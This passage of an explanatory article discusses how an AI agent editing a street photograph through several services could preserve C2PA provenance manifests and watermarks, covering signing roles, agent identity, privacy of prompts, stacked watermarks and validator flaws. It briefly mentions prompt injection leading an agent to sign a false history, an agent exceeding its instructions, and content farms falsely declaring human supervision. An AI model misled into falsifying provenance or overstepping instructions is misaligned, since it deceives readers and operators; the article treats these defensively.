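Only the operator has to do any work to check and repair the record this way. A shared status message would require every tool maker to adopt it, and a maker gains little from announcing that its product drops manifests. Privacy is also a concern, since every company in the chain would receive whatever the manifest contains, such as the photographer's location. The operator could redact the location before the first outside call, but this would add another manifest to the history.

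According to C2PA's announcement, the companion guide published with the white paper covers how to choose tools that attach and preserve credentials by default. An agent could follow this advice by making preservation one of its criteria for selecting a tool. It would then have fewer tools to choose from, which could make some edits worse because agents often need specialised methods.

### Who should sign?

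A C2PA signature normally comes from the maker of the software or hardware that wrote the manifest. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) separates this signature from the identity of a person or organisation that had a role in making the picture. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions*, a large organisation can prove its identity with its own certificate, while an individual can use a third party that collects and verifies evidence of identity, such as online accounts.

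This separation is useful for agents because the companies involved know different things:

| Statement about the street scene | Who has first-hand knowledge |
|---|---|
| A camera recorded the scene | The camera |
| A generative model redrew this part of the frame | The inpainting service |
| The agent chose this service and accepted its result | The agent's operator |
| The photographer asked for the passer-by's removal | The photographer and the operator |

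If only the operator signed, the history would be short and would include the photographer's requests, but readers would have to trust the operator's account of what other companies' models did. If only the tools signed, each record would come directly from the tool that made the edit, but any tool that didn't sign would leave a gap, and nobody would record why the agent chose each edit.

The better rule is for the service and the operator each to sign for what they observed. A service would sign for its own edit, and the operator would sign for any step whose tool returned no manifest. The operator would also add a final manifest with the choices that only its software had recorded. The finished watercolour would have six manifests: one from the camera, one from the operator for the crop, three from the services and a final one from the operator.

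This division depends on the operator having an identity that others can verify. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords software uses to call a service. A shared key doesn't identify which agent made the request. The paper also notes that MCP leaves identity out of scope by design.

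A manifest doesn't need every kind of identity, though. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish a model, an agent configured with instructions and tools, a particular running copy of the agent, and the authority a person has delegated to it. For the street scene, the operator's name and the agent's version would be enough to answer most questions. An identifier for the running copy would mainly help the operator find the right log.

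The operator also has to protect its signing key. Otsuka and colleagues point out that attackers can manipulate an agent through text planted in the material it reads, and can steal its credentials. If the language model could sign whatever it wrote, planted text might lead it to sign a false history. Ordinary software should therefore hold the key, record the actual tool calls, and sign only what it has recorded.

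#### How often to sign

C2PA's implementation guidance recommends signing as rarely as possible, at significant moments such as when a picture is created or exported from an editing program. Each signing takes time, may require online services, and adds a manifest for readers to validate.

Requiring a signature for every tool call would conflict with this advice. Suppose an agent tries three methods at each of four steps and accepts one result each time. The tools would sign 12 pictures, including eight that the agent discarded.

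Signing a picture only when it passes from one company to another would reduce the conflict, since one manifest can cover all the edits an operator makes on its own computers before the next outside call.

The rejected attempts are harder to avoid, because the agent decides whether to accept a result only after an outside service has returned it. The service could return unsigned results, store their hashes temporarily, and sign a result if the agent's software requested it. Each accepted edit would then need a second request, and if the service was offline when that request was made, the provenance record would have a gap.

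### Recording who chose each edit

A newspaper that received the street scene might want to know whether the photographer asked the agent to remove the passer-by or the agent chose to do so when asked for "a cleaner picture". The pixels would be the same either way. For each edit, a useful record would show whether a person requested it or the agent chose it, and whether a person approved the result before delivery.

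In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) argues that agents shift attention from whether the pixels are authentic to which actions, tools and permissions produced a result. Internet engineers have begun to draft protocols for the permissions. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026; an individual draft, not an adopted standard) gives the example of a rental service that receives a request from one company's agent. That agent is acting for another company's agent, which is acting for a person. The service can't currently verify that the person granted the authority, or that neither agent gave itself more authority than it received.

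The upscaling company would face the same problem if the photographer's agent hired a specialist retouching agent. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) proposes delegation chains in which an agent can't pass on more authority than it has, and signed receipts for the agent's actions, including calls to MCP tools. A manifest could include the hash of such a receipt, so an investigator could later match the picture to the operator's records. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying authority across more than one handover.

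However, permission for an edit is separate from its provenance. The photographer might authorise a misleading edit, and an agent might exceed its instructions while its software records the edit accurately.

An operator can also lie about supervision. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes extending C2PA with fields for agents, including one for whether a person supervised a web document. It acknowledges that an AI content farm could falsely declare its documents supervised. A signature would identify who made the declaration, which helps if the lie is discovered, but it wouldn't show that a person had looked at the document.

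#### The privacy objection

A detailed record of choices could also expose the person who made them. Flanagan (2026) warns in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that instructions to an agent can reveal what people want, what limits they face and what they are willing to delegate. If the same identifier appeared in every job, different services could link a person's activities.

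Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her distributors require C2PA-enabled software, which asked for her name, email address and country during installation. That software could expose her as the source, even if she used no AI.

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* observes that some users want creators' identities always attached to their work, but not all creators want to be identified. C2PA's specifications allow redaction and call for people to opt in, but companies can build products that override this guidance.

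A manifest can record who chose an edit without naming them. Flanagan points out that a service can often verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. A manifest could similarly state that "the user" requested the removal and "the agent" chose the upscaler, with a new random identifier for each job.

Prompts need more care, because a request to remove a former partner from a photograph could disclose a separation to everyone who receives the picture, even if the edit itself is invisible. C2PA's guidance allows signers to encrypt an assertion under a custom label, so that only people with the key can read it. Alternatively, the operator could keep the prompt in its own log, combine it with a secret random number, and put only a hash of the two in the manifest. The secret number would prevent anyone from confirming a guess at a short prompt. In a dispute, the operator could produce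 the prompt and the number to prove what the photographer had asked for. Either method gives ordinary readers less information, but they rarely need the photographer's exact words.

### Marking the finished picture again

The operator could add a new watermark after the last edit, just before the software computes the hash and signs the final manifest. This watermark would only have to survive whatever happens to the picture after delivery, not the inpainting, upscaling or watercolour steps. EU law may require the operator to mark the picture anyway.

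An identifier would be more useful than a fixed "made by AI" message. If a social network removed the manifest, the identifier could lead to a stored copy of the whole history, which would show that the picture began as a camera photograph. The operator would have to maintain the repository of these copies. It would also have to avoid linking identifiers to users' accounts without a good reason, because that would create the same privacy problem as the identifier in Microsoft Paint.

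The picture may already contain watermarks from several earlier services. A mark from an unrelated system should affect a watermark's decoder much as faint noise does, and designers usually train decoders to tolerate such noise, so marks from unrelated systems may coexist well. Two messages from the same system are more likely to interfere, because the encoder may put both in the same places.

OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, so this could happen when one company's model edits the other's picture. A detector might read the newer message, the older one or an unusable mixture. Finding out which would require testing particular pairs of watermarks in both orders.

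Extra watermarks also change the image more visibly. If the patterns are unrelated and equally strong, the typical change to a pixel grows with the square root of their number, so four watermarks change it about twice as much as one. A standard could limit this by having each service look for its own older mark and update it instead of adding another. A service shouldn't deliberately overwrite another company's mark, because that mark may be the only remaining evidence of an earlier edit.

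### Comparing the marks before signing

An honest agent can deliver a picture whose watermark indicates AI but whose valid manifest does not. The joint check in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tests finished pictures for this conflict, but signing software could run the same comparison earlier.

If a colour-editing tool checked a picture for a watermark before signing, it might find evidence of AI even if an earlier tool had dropped the picture's manifest. C2PA would let it list the picture as an ingredient with a digitalSourceType, but the available values describe how an image was made, and a detected watermark can't establish that.

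C2PA also doesn't allow a source-type field and a manifest on the same ingredient, so the field would be unavailable if the editor had recovered the camera's manifest and attached it. A separate field that records which watermark the signer found in the incoming picture would solve both problems, and would leave the interpretation to the reader.

The editor should add this note and still sign the picture. If it didn't sign, an honest user's picture would also lose its record of the colour change, and someone could prevent a genuine photograph from being signed by copying an AI watermark into it.

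The check has drawbacks. Some companies restrict their detectors, and sending a client's unpublished picture to several of them could breach confidentiality. Checking for more watermarks also produces more false alarms. If a program checked for all 44 watermarks on C2PA's soft-binding list, and each check independently flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake, about 4.3% of them would trigger at least one false alarm. A program could check for fewer watermarks if earlier manifests listed the ones each tool had added, but that list is missing when a tool has dropped the manifest.

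### Weaknesses in the signed record

More signatures help only if the programs that check them work reliably. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) summarises a security analysis of C2PA that included formal methods, which use mathematics to look for flaws in a protocol. The researchers conclude that C2PA isn't ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

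Golaszewski and colleagues find that C2PA achieves none of five security goals. The specifications claim only two of them, that validators should detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of a file that the hash covers. The researchers add three that they consider essential: protection of the whole file, agreement between signer and validator about the time-stamp, and agreement among validators about whether a claim is valid.

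Their main reason is that validators don't have to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate. In one case, a photographer used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while another conforming validator reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation.

Disagreement between validators causes more trouble when an agent edits the image. The agent's software might accept the photographer's manifest using one validator, while a newspaper rejects the finished chain using another. C2PA already has fields for the result of validating an ingredient. Also recording the validator, its version and its trust list would help explain the disagreement but wouldn't resolve it.

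Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced a trusted time-stamp without invalidating the signature. In a chain, each manifest contains a hash of the previous one, so a later change to the previous manifest's time-stamp should be detectable. The newest manifest lacks this protection because no later signature covers it yet.

The researchers also altered location data that Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves outside the hash, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA allows these exclusions so that people can remove private information. Golaszewski and colleagues instead propose additional signatures for such redactions, which would protect the data but require still more signing.

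Unlike most of these problems, expiry can affect an honest picture without anyone misusing a key or altering the file. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. An operator should therefore make sure that every manifest in the history has a trusted time-stamp. C2PA provides a special manifest for adding one when an earlier signer, such as an offline camera, couldn't.

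Golaszewski and colleagues recommend mandatory revocation checks, time-stamps that nobody can replace unnoticed, consistent validators, protection of the whole file and independent security audits. They report that version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since a check can reveal to the certificate's issuer that someone is examining a picture. The researchers reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better than the online checks it permits.

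### Testing whole chains

Golaszewski and colleagues report that C2PA's conformance programme relies largely on companies' own statements and doesn't examine how the products work. A published test of complete editing chains would give operators better evidence. It could run the same signed and watermarked pictures through fixed sequences of tools and check the file after every step.

For each file, testers would record whether the manifest was present and valid, and how much of the earlier history it contained. For watermarks, they would need both the detector's score and its yes-or-no result, along with unmarked copies of the pictures for comparison.

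The order of edits matters too. Four tools can be applied in 24 orders, so testing 300 pictures in each order would produce 7,200 finished pictures and require 28,800 edits. Testers could reduce this to 19,200 edits by reusing intermediate pictures when orders start with the same steps, such as a crop followed by inpainting. If a mark survived in all 300 pictures for one order, the true failure rate for that order would probably be below about 1%.

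Testing fixed chains of tools measures how the tools behave but not how the agent chooses them. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a second test would have to give agents the same request many times and record which tools they chose. An agent could score badly because it often picked a tool that drops manifests, even if every other tool preserved them.

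Companies could object that the results would soon be out of date, because they change their models often and without notice. A detailed table of which editors erase which watermarks could also help people who want to remove them. Testers could share the results with the companies first and publish only broad rates for generative edits. Publishing results for manifests carries less risk, since anyone can already delete a manifest without special tools.

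### The street scene under these rules

Suppose the agent's operator follows all of these rules, but the tools behave as they do now. The photographer gives the agent the signed street scene. The crop library drops the camera's manifest, so the operator's software detects the loss and signs a new manifest for the crop, listing the photograph as its parent. If the inpainting service returns a file without a manifest, the software signs one for that edit too. After the watercolour step, the software checks the history for gaps, adds a new watermark, signs the final manifest and stores a copy.

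| Loss in the original example | What the rules would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The crop library drops the camera's manifest | The operator restores the link to the photograph | Readers have to trust the operator's account of the crop |
| A service returns an AI edit without a manifest | The operator records the service and the use of AI | The company that made the edit hasn't vouched for it |
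| The history omits who chose an edit | The operator records the request and the agent's choice | The statement could be false |
| A later tool signs a picture without mentioning earlier AI edits | A check before signing can find a surviving watermark | The check misses marks that an edit has erased |
| Generative edits weaken earlier watermarks | The final watermark leads to the stored history | The earlier watermarks are still lost |
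| A social network removes the manifest | The final watermark can help recover it | A large crop or another generative edit can defeat the lookup |
| Redrawing erases earlier generator fingerprints | Nothing | The earlier traces are lost |

The rules would prevent most accidental losses in the signed record, and the operator could follow nearly all of them without waiting for the other companies. They would protect signals in the pixels much less. A watermark that the photographer added before the job could still disappear in the watercolour step, unless the style-transfer company used a method such as SafeMark.

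The photographer also still needs to keep the original file, in case somebody questions what the inpainting service removed.
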